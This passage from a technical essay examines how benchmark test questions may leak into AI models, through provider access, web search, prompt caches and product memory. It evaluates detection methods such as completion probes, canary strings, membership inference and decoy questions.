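OpenAI's gap = effect of difficulty + effect of having the solutions

Subtracting Claude's gap from GPT-5.4 Pro's removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose Claude scored 46 per cent on the 237 problems and 36 per cent on the 53. Its 10-point gap would match GPT-5.4 Pro's, and there would be no sign that the solutions had helped OpenAI. If Claude scored 44 per cent on both, GPT-5.4 Pro's whole 10-point gap would need an explanation other than difficulty. Claude's scores here are invented, because Epoch AI's announcements give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI has the results for other companies' models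 and could publish those scores without revealing any questions.

This only works if the same problems are hard for every model. That seems roughly true of FrontierMath. Epoch AI sorted its accumulated runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 165 of the 290 problems were solved in at least one run. Of those, 140 were solved by runs in two or more groups.

Claude's scores also vary by chance, but much of that noise cancels if the evaluator compares the models problem by problem. If the correlation between two models' successes is 0.6, about the level researchers found among programs that label ImageNet photographs, the margin of error on the effect in Tiers 1–3 would fall from about 15 points to 13. Averaging over many companies' models could bring it down to about 9, still too wide to detect a boost of a few points.

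The evaluator also has to test the models under similar conditions. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved. OpenAI ran that test itself, and Epoch AI marked the answers. Epoch AI thinks the likely explanation is that ChatGPT Agent was the only model in the collection with web search. Unexpected successes can have causes other than the provider's access to the questions. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

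Anthropic, Google and xAI are suitable controls for the effect of the solutions because they too had received FrontierMath questions through testing. Measuring the effect of the questions themselves would require a developer that had not received them. Epoch AI came close to this comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it says it ran through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". But Fireworks' API failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3. Only about 18 of those would have been among the 53 with held-back solutions.

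### Wrong answers in the key

The gap in Tiers 1–3 may also have come from mistakes in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version that followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. These changes affected 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, including the few it had published.

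Faulty problems could produce a gap without contamination if they were more common in one part. Suppose a third of the problems with shared solutions and half of those with held-back solutions were faulty. A model that solved three-quarters of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 50 per cent on the first part and about 38 per cent on the second. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was slightly smaller than that.

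The errors are also a better test for contamination than the scores. If OpenAI had trained a model on a solution with a wrong final answer, the model might give that answer, which would have counted as correct under the old key. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance. But it could make the same mistake as the problem's author. To test for this, an evaluator could check whether other companies' models gave the same wrong answers, and whether OpenAI's models also matched wrong answers that Epoch AI had held back.

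Epoch AI reports that one of the published problems had an error in its statement, and that several models gave the correct answer to the problem as printed. They must have worked it out rather than recited the key. This is a single problem, but Epoch AI could run the same check on every unpublished problem with a wrong answer in the old key.

Version 2 has made the original comparison harder to repeat. Epoch AI says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the benchmark and doesn't give a new count of held-back problems or solutions. If OpenAI didn't receive the corrected solutions, the problems they answer could form a new, much larger held-back set.

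Scores have also risen so far that there is little room for a gap. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected version, so learning every solution could add at most 13 points. If about 50 problems are still held back, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap. On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points, so access to most of the original solutions didn't keep OpenAI ahead, though GPT-5.5 may still have gained something from them.

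Epoch AI has since added a test with no answer key for a company to buy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. At the start there are no known solutions for a model to have learned, but this changes as people and AI systems publish proofs.

### ARC Prize's public and semi-private scores

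ARC Prize holds back none of its semi-private puzzles from the providers it tests, so it compares scores on those puzzles with scores on its public ones. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* states that companies are more likely to overfit to the public set. The policy adds that if the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, this can be a sign that the semi-private set is becoming exposed too.

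A narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores is weak evidence of exposure, because the gap also narrows when models get better. Suppose the public puzzles are somewhat easier, so that a model's odds of solving one are always 1.65 times its odds of solving a semi-private one. A model that scored 50 per cent on the semi-private set would score about 62 per cent on the public set, a gap of 12 points. The gap would be about 4 points for a later model that scored 90 per cent on the semi-private set, and about half a point for one that scored 98.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5 per cent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score could not have been more than 1.5 points higher, whether or not it had learned any of the puzzles.

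The direction of the change also depends on which set is harder, and that differs between versions of the test. The policy gives the relative difficulty of the sets and the largest difference that ARC Prize accepts between the two scores. The last column below follows from the difficulty:

| Version | Harder set | Accepted difference | Likely effect if models learned the semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
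| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points | The gap narrows |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points | Semi-private scores rise above public ones |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points | The gap widens |

ARC Prize's interpretation fits only the first version. On ARC-AGI-3, a narrowing gap would be more consistent with models learning the public puzzles. If a company's models learned both sets to a similar extent, the gap might barely change in any version.

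The accepted differences apply to open-source submissions from outside researchers, where they can help detect a program tuned to the public puzzles. ARC Prize Foundation does not require commercial models to meet them. The 3-point limit is also very strict for tests of this size. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles and 120 public evaluation puzzles. If a program can solve half the puzzles of this kind, and both sets are random samples of them, its two scores will be within 3 points of each other only about a third of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty should bring the scores closer, but probably not enough to keep them reliably within 3 points, especially as ARC Prize uses a single run.

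The gap would be more useful if ARC Prize compared odds instead of percentage points and looked at each company separately. A provider's models might improve on the semi-private puzzles, relative to the public ones, soon after the provider first received the semi-private set. If models from companies without that set showed no such change, exposure would be a reasonable explanation.

### Whether private tests stay useful longer

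Evaluators might hope that a private test would at least go on distinguishing between models for longer than a public one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such an advantage in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that any model has reached. To measure this, they divide the difference between the first and fifth scores by its estimated margin of chance error, which gives *R*, and calculate

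saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models have almost the same score. On MATH-500, where the top five were within 1 point of each other, it was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, they were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, Fisher's test on a simple count of saturated benchmarks would have given a *p* of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study is therefore very weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference.

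The team's more consistent findings were that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. The saturation categories also depend on how much weight the index gives to the number of questions. The index uses the square root of that number, so 2,500 questions count as 50. When the team used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 per cent kept the same category.

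If private tests really do saturate as fast as public ones, there are several possible reasons. Models may be getting better at the tasks, in which case hiding the questions would not slow saturation. Companies may be training on similar questions, which doesn't require access to the private ones. Or providers may be learning the private questions when evaluators send them. Akhtar and colleagues mostly favour the second explanation, arguing that models adapt to a fixed style of test even without a leak. LiveBench suggests that a test can saturate without providers learning its questions. Its owners replace questions regularly to limit contamination, but its index was still 0.99, with top scores of only about 79 per cent.

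Akhtar and colleagues also overstate one piece of evidence for contamination. They write that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples "during training" and cite Balloccu and colleagues, who estimated only how many examples researchers had sent to ChatGPT.

The index could even make a contaminated test look much more useful than before if only one company's models had learned the questions. If the top five models all scored between 40 and 42 per cent on a private test of 290 problems, the test would count as highly saturated, with an index of about 0.99. If one of them then gained 25 points from solutions that only its maker had, the gap between first and fifth place would grow, and the index would fall to about 0.1.

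## Asking the model whether it remembers the test

Differences between scores can have many causes, so researchers also look for test material in the model itself. Asking a model outright whether it has seen a question is not useful, because its statements about its own training are unreliable, as Arjmandi found with cut-off dates. Researchers get better evidence by checking for output that the model could hardly produce unless it had trained on the test.

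Some probes need only the model's answers, but others need token probabilities, the chances that the model assigns to each possible next token. Providers of hosted models often withhold these, or give them only for the model's own output and not for text the evaluator supplies.

### Finishing the question

In a completion probe, the evaluator sends the model the first part of a text and checks whether it continues with the rest. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses passages of 50 tokens. The model receives the first 25, picks the most likely token at every step, and succeeds only if it reproduces the next 25 exactly. Looser versions ignore differences in capitalization or allow a few changed characters.

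A long match is good evidence because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give a rough formula for the chance that a model produces the text by luck:

chance of a false match ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If the second half of a maths problem contains five arbitrary two-digit numbers, there are about 5.9 billion ways to fill them in. An evaluator could try a thousand prompts and still have almost no chance of the model matching them by chance. Matching a predictable ending such as "What is the capital of France?" would prove nothing, because the model could guess it without having seen the question.

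Even a long match doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When the team also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent. Some passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without memorising the passage.

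Near-copies are less of a worry for a sealed question, as long as its author invented it rather than adapting it from a textbook. If a model completed such a question word for word, a leak would be the most likely explanation. The match would not show whether the text came from the provider's logs or from a contributor who had posted it online.

### Picking out the true wording

An evaluator with token probabilities can also check whether the model finds the true wording of a question more probable than paraphrases of it. The weakness of this probe is that authors polish the version they use, and a model may prefer a well-written sentence that it has never met. Zhang and colleagues show that a random draw solves the problem. The evaluator writes all the versions first and lets chance decide which one goes into the test. A model that has not trained on the question can't know the result of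 the draw, so

chance of a false alarm ≤ *k* / *N*

where *N* is the number of versions and the evaluator raises the alarm if the true one is among the model's top *k*.

With ten versions and *k* = 1, the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, which is too high for a single question but falls quickly when several questions are combined. If each of 20 questions has ten versions, a model that was not trained on them will rank the true version first for two questions on average, and for eight or more in only about one in 2,400 tests.

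Sealed questions suit this method better than published texts do, because other people write about a text only once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of writing about Harry Potter.

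An evaluator who can't get token probabilities can show the model all ten versions in random order and ask which one it recognises. The same arithmetic applies, but the provider then receives every version.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a random code, that the owners of a test put in its files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to work by Carlini and others in 2018. The best-known canary appears in every task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. If a model reproduces the code, its training data probably included at least one such document.

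Several leading models reproduce the BIG-bench canary code. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* names GPT-4 and two older Claude models, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model could have learned the code without training on any test questions, because other benchmarks have built it into their own canaries and people have put it in blog posts about AI evaluation. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, therefore goes too far in taking reproduction of the code as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

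A Google employee replied that the company filters out the text of benchmark questions instead of looking for canaries, and that he thinks this works better. That may well be true for public tests, but Google can't filter out a sealed test this way, so a canary would be more useful for one. The evaluator's script would have to send the canary with each question, which could also reveal to the model that it was being tested. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) also points out that canaries don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

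*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between people, tries to detect leaks of its private questions with a canary, a 28-character marker attached to every private question. But its public files carry the same marker, so a model's reproducing it proves a leak only if the model's developers never had access to those files. That is nearly impossible to establish, because anyone can download them. A separate marker for the private questions would work better.

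*AgentFairBench* also looks for near-matches, in case a model gets a character wrong. This is sensible, but 22 of the marker's 28 characters are the test's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed those and got all six random characters wrong would still match 79 per cent of the marker.

An evaluator could add a different random number to the prompts it sends each provider. Zhang and colleagues suggest nine-digit numbers for marking news articles, and the same would work for test prompts. If company A's next model can complete the number sent with A's prompts, the evaluator learns whose copy leaked, and the chance of a lucky guess is one in a billion per attempt. If the evaluator has access to token probabilities, it could detect a fainter memory by ranking the true number against thousands of unused ones. On a 200-question test, the number would appear in the provider's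 log at least 200 times, so a model would probably learn it more easily than any single question. A provider could still remove the number when cleaning the data, perhaps without noticing.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical guess at whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) defined the basic problem and showed that such inference could work against models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. With language models, the simplest method is to guess that the model trained on the text if its loss on that text is low. But any model has a low loss on an ordinary sentence, whether or not it trained on it. Stronger methods therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

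Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well membership inference works with few budget constraints. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them for each attack. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

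When each model trained once on a typical amount of text, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's AUC was 0.553. Repetition raised the AUC, from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten for a 140-million-parameter model. Texts that came late in training, as provider logs probably would, were also easier to detect.

The method was much less reliable on individual texts than on average. For many texts it performed close to chance, and its answer could change with the order of the model's training data. Even among the 1,000 texts that it most strongly identified as training data for one model, 287 had not been used to train that model.

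Hayes and colleagues knew what their models had trained on, so they could count the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model. To find the false-alarm rate, an outsider would need versions of the model trained without the text, but couldn't obtain the data or afford the training. Some researchers substitute newer texts, which the model can't have trained on. But these mention different events and differ in style, so a method may appear to detect training when it only detects the text's age.

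Pooling the guesses over a whole test strengthens a weak signal, but it also strengthens the effect of any difference in style between the test and the comparison texts. Without a random draw or something similar, membership inference is at most a reason to investigate further.

### What OpenAI recovered from SWE-bench Verified

The clearest recent case of a successful probe involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The reference answer is the fix a human programmer wrote.

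OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains that the company first became suspicious of its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the software might have gained this parameter in about version 4.1, which was correct.

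OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had stored, and could change that model's instructions or write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

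Gemini 3 Flash gave the most convincing answer. Given little more than the task's identifier, it produced a nearly exact summary of the bug and the complete fix, including the line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5.2 received the identifier and a fragment of the bug report, and supplied the missing words, the right function and the new check. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the check a few lines too early, before the code had finished looking up the username. Claude Opus 4.5 received a description of the problem and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code that every model receives during the test. Claude had clearly memorised some of the project's code and could connect it to the bug, but this helps less than memorising a hidden answer would.

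OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't provide a value for *c*, the share of learned questions in the score formula. OpenAI also ran the probe on another test, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it withdrew the endorsement in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) explains that it did so because of faulty tasks.

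The audit is good evidence that leading commercial models memorise test material and that a patient questioner can recover some of it. It isn't evidence of a leak through a provider, because the bug reports, code and fixes are all public, and many companies train on the projects they come from.

### ARC's colours

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* reported a subtler sign of familiarity. An ARC puzzle consists of small grids with a number from 0 to 9 in each cell. People usually see the numbers as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta under ARC's convention. ARC Prize sends models only the numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor its colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while reasoning about a puzzle.

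This was very unlikely to be luck. Even if the model had assigned ARC's ten colours to the numbers at random, it would have got both right only once in 90 tries, and nothing had prompted it to use colours. ARC Prize reasonably concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

But the public and sealed puzzles use the same colours, so a model can learn the code without training on any sealed puzzles. Companies also train on the public puzzles deliberately. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on puzzles from the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1. It said it had not trained on the semi-private set, which was used for the reported scores. Google may have done something similar with Gemini, or may only have collected ARC material from the web.

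ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helps models solve its sealed puzzles, because the public puzzles are so similar to them. It could not determine whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how large the effect was. Practice on similar puzzles would be enough to produce the overfitting.

To show that a model had learned a sealed puzzle, an evaluator would need it to reproduce a detail that appears only in that puzzle. Each puzzle contains several examples, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. A capable model can work out the output from the rule, but much of the input is the author's arbitrary choice. If a model received the first example and reproduced the second example's input grid cell by cell, puzzle-solving skill would be a poor explanation for the match.

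### When the model produces nothing

A failed probe proves little, partly because of the output filters that Balloccu and colleagues mention and partly because the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. OpenAI allowed 15 turns per task, with full knowledge of the answers, and most evaluators would give up sooner.

A model may also be unable to recite a text it trained on. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their method had correctly identified as training data among its top 1,000. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

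Training on test questions can raise a model's score without making it able to recite them. Wang, Li and colleagues trained reasoning models on test questions and worked-out answers, and found that scores rose while most detection methods, including completion probes, did little better than chance. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 60 to 69 per cent, but the completion probe had an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

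An evaluator can make a negative result somewhat more informative by trying the same probe on material the model has almost certainly trained on, such as an old public test. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the sealed test is uninformative. If it works on the public test but not the sealed one, the model probably hasn't memorized the sealed questions as strongly as the public ones. But public questions may appear in the training data hundreds of times, so the model could still have learned a sealed question from a few copies without the probe detecting it.

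### Probing without giving the test away again

Probing a hosted model sends test material to the provider again, and some probes disclose more than the original test did:

| Probe | Needs token probabilities | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a question | No | Part of the question |
| Ranking the true wording against paraphrases | Yes | Every version of the question |
| Completing a canary | No | No questions, only a cue for the marker |
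| Membership inference | Yes | The whole question |
| An audit like OpenAI's | No | Hints to the tested model's provider, and the questions and answers to the company running the questioner |

The probe adds new copies of the questions to the provider's logs before the provider trains its next model, and the request to recite them identifies them as test questions. Downloading the model, where possible, avoids both problems and gives the evaluator full access to token probabilities.

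For hosted models, the evaluator can probe with decoys, extra questions written only for this purpose. The evaluator sends them in the same run as the real test, through the same account, and never counts them in a score. If a later model has memorized the decoys, the real questions from the same log have probably entered its training data too.

Decoys also allow a fair version of membership inference. Suppose the evaluator writes 100 pairs of similar decoys and flips a coin for each pair to decide which question to send with the test and which to keep sealed. When the provider's next model comes out, the evaluator measures its loss on both questions in each pair. If the model did not train on the log, the question that was sent will have the lower loss in about half the pairs, and the chance of this happening in 62 or more pairs is only about 1 per cent. Flipping coins addresses Zhang and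 colleagues' objection, because only chance decided which questions the provider received.

How often this would detect real training depends on how strong the traces are. If the exposed question had the lower loss 70 per cent of the time, about the best that Hayes and colleagues achieved under typical conditions, the evaluator would reach 62 pairs in about 97 of 100 tests. At 55 per cent, the rate for their largest model, the evaluator would do so in only about one test in ten. An ordinary evaluator also has no reference models, though repeated runs would help by leaving several copies of each decoy in the log.

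Each set of pairs works only once per provider, because the probe reveals the questions that the evaluator had kept back. The method also requires the provider to supply token probabilities for the evaluator's text. If the provider doesn't supply them, the evaluator can compare how much of each question the model completes, but this will probably detect only the most strongly memorized questions.

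An evaluator who didn't plan ahead can probe the model with questions that the provider has already received and that no longer count towards any score. It is best to do this before publishing the questions, because afterwards a model could have learned them from the web.

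## Web search, caches and memory between sessions

Probing a model can only find test material that its weights contain. The model can also find test questions outside its weights, on a web page it opens or in notes a product saved from an earlier conversation. Its score can then rise even though the snapshot hasn't changed. Prompt caches, which also worry some evaluators, keep data from earlier requests but can't give the model an earlier answer.

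### Finding the answer key online

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often search agents come across the answers to a test while taking it. The researchers ran three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). People had uploaded copies of all three tests, with answers, to Hugging Face. The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the test while answering it.

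This happened on about 3.4 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1 per cent in SimpleQA and 2 to 4 per cent in GPQA, depending on the agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents scored higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, one by more than 10 points and the other by about 20. Those questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. If that means percentage points, the leaked answers added only about half a point to the overall Humanity's Last Exam score.

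The count is rough because it misses copies on other websites and matches only a few letters in the page's address, so a Hugging Face dataset about athletes would count as a copy of "hle". The team also tried agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Some of the uploaded copies no longer contained the tests' canary strings, so a filter for those strings would have missed them.

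In a later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six medical tests, mostly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research. Pages that contained both a question and its answer helped the agent a great deal, but pages with only the question did not reliably help, and neither did search results that pointed to a test's files. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the agent had the right answer in 8 per cent of cases at the step when it opened a page with both, and in 90 per cent one step later. The team counted steps with no answer as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. They estimate that leaked answers inflated scores by up to 4 per cent.

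An agent can find many leaked answers and gain little from them if it already answers most of the questions correctly without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without.

An agent can't find a sealed question by searching the web unless somebody has put it online, but it may find the document the question came from. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources, found no leaked answers on the same 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of published medical papers, its leakage rate was 78 per cent. Evaluators who write secret questions from public papers should expect the same problem.

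### The 2011 preprint

An agent can look things up without cheating. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, while solving a Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath, apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

To tell research from a leak, evaluators can ask whether the page would exist if nobody had written the test. An uploaded answer key or a forum thread about question 41 exists only because of the test. The preprint would exist anyway, since it appeared 13 years before Epoch AI announced FrontierMath. A human mathematician with a library could also have used it, so Epoch AI had good reason to count the solution as correct.

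The preprint still changed what the problem measured. The problem's author wanted to test whether a model could work through a long argument, but GPT-5.4 Pro mainly showed that it could recognise a useful result and apply it. That skill is probably more useful, but evaluators who care about the difference could report such solutions separately. One problem is worth about 2 percentage points on a 48-problem test.

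Han and colleagues tried to filter out leaked answers automatically by hiding every page published after a test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. The filter may have lowered scores by removing both leaked answers and legitimate newer sources. It also relied on the dates websites give their pages, so undated pages could get through.

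For a sealed test, a full record of what the agent searched for and opened is better evidence, but many commercial agents supply only a final report and a list of web addresses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had another language model read the retrieved pages and judge whether they contained the answer. On one test, that model caught 83 per cent of the cases that people had identified, with no false alarms. An evaluator who uses this method should run the judging model on their own computer so that another provider doesn't receive the answer key.

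### What a search query gives away

Web search can also leak a sealed question, so the ARC Prize Foundation leaves it off. The search company receives the agent's queries, and so does any site whose own search box the agent uses. None of these companies has signed the evaluator's contract with the model's provider.

Search companies don't normally publish the queries they log, so a logged query usually just adds one more private copy of the question. Publishing the agent's logs is riskier, because an evaluator who releases them for transparency could put a sealed question online without noticing. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread test questions beyond their original source.

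Turning search off also prevents the evaluator from measuring how well a model does research. An evaluator who needs to measure that could give the agent a fixed collection of documents on a closed network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar, mainly so that every agent has the same sources.

### What a prompt cache keeps

Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token it computes intermediate values, called key-value states, which it uses as it writes. With prompt caching, the provider saves these values for the beginning of a prompt. If another request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them, which is faster and cheaper than computing them again.

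The cache gives the model no new information, because the server uses the saved values only when the request already contains the text that produced them. An earlier answer can affect a new one only if the evaluator includes it in the new prompt. OpenAI's developer documentation says that the model generates a new response each time, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that caching has no effect on the output.

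Some applications use a response cache, which stores a finished answer and returns it when the same question comes in again. An evaluator who sends questions through an intermediary service should check for this, because ten repeated runs could return ten copies of one answer. That would hide the chance variation that the repeats are supposed to average out.

Prompt caches raise a privacy problem when different customers share one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and then another sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. They measured how long the first token of the reply to the second prompt took to arrive, and compared this with the times for completely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching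 only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of those, different users shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the 7, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search software. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within a customer's organisation. After the researchers reported the results privately, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped the sharing.

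OpenAI and Anthropic now state that different organisations never share a cache. On its own API, Anthropic also separates the workspaces within one organisation. When OpenAI introduced caching, it promised to remove cached values within an hour of their last use, but it now keeps them for up to 24 hours.

Middlemen have partly undone this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, accounts shared caches at all three providers. OpenRouter had sent everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as coming from one customer. Sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still found cache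 sharing in 12 of the 28 OpenRouter models it tested.

The risk to a sealed test is small. Someone who already has the question could learn that another customer sent it recently. Reconstructing unknown text is much harder, though on one route Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive pieces of a secret they had planted themselves. Many test questions are too short to cache unless long instructions come before them, since the minimum is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's.

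### How a product remembers

Cross-session memory gives the model text from earlier conversations. The product may save a sentence, a summary or the whole transcript, and it inserts whatever seems relevant into the prompt of a later conversation.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the app can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. If an evaluator emailed the answer key to a colleague and connected the email account they used, the model could be exposed to the key even if the evaluator never typed it into a chat. ChatGPT can also use memories when it writes a web search query, so the query could include text from an old session.

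How far a memory reaches, and how to avoid it, depends on the product:

| Product or feature | What carries text forward | Usual scope | How to start empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, files, connected apps | One account | Unpersonalized temporary chat |
| ChatGPT with project-only memory | Other chats in the project | One project | New project with project-only memory |
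| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Instruction files and the agent's own notes | Project, user or organisation | Clean machine with none of these files |
| OpenAI's API with a link to an earlier response | The linked conversation | That conversation | Leave out the link |
| Plain API call | Nothing | One request | Already empty |

Deleting a chat that contains a test question doesn't necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT made from it, so the evaluator has to delete both. Turning memory off leaves the old chats in place, and ChatGPT may make new memories from them once someone turns memory back on.

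Temporary chats used to be a simple way to keep memory out of a test. When OpenAI introduced memory, it told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats would not use it. Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that this changed in late August 2026. A temporary chat can now read existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, although OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* confirms that neither setting creates new memories. An evaluator who follows older advice could run a test with memory on while believing it is off.

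Agents that work on a computer can leave notes in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Claude Code docs map* lists both instruction files, called CLAUDE.md, and an automatic memory. If an agent writes down how it fixed task 12 and the evaluator then tests a newer model in the same folder, the new model can start from those notes. The provider has done nothing wrong in this case, and the evaluator can keep the notes from carrying over by wiping the machine between runs.

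A plain API call normally includes nothing from earlier calls, only the new prompt and any standing instructions that the provider adds. This is why the developer of a chatbot built on the API usually resends the whole conversation with every message. If a call to OpenAI's API uses the "previous_response_id" parameter, however, the server supplies the earlier conversation. Evaluators should search their scripts for this parameter and for any other feature that keeps a session open.

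Memory is most harmful when somebody has discussed the answers in the chat. If the evaluator only asked the questions, the product can retrieve the model's own earlier attempts, which may well be wrong. If the evaluator also corrected the model, for example by replying "no, it's 42", the product can retrieve that correction too.

### When a guess looks like a leak

Language models invent plausible text, so an output that seems to come from another conversation may be made up. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes how the security company's staff deliberately triggered errors in Google's Gemini API and got back what looked like another customer's programming notebook. They had sent nothing about programming and found no identical text online.

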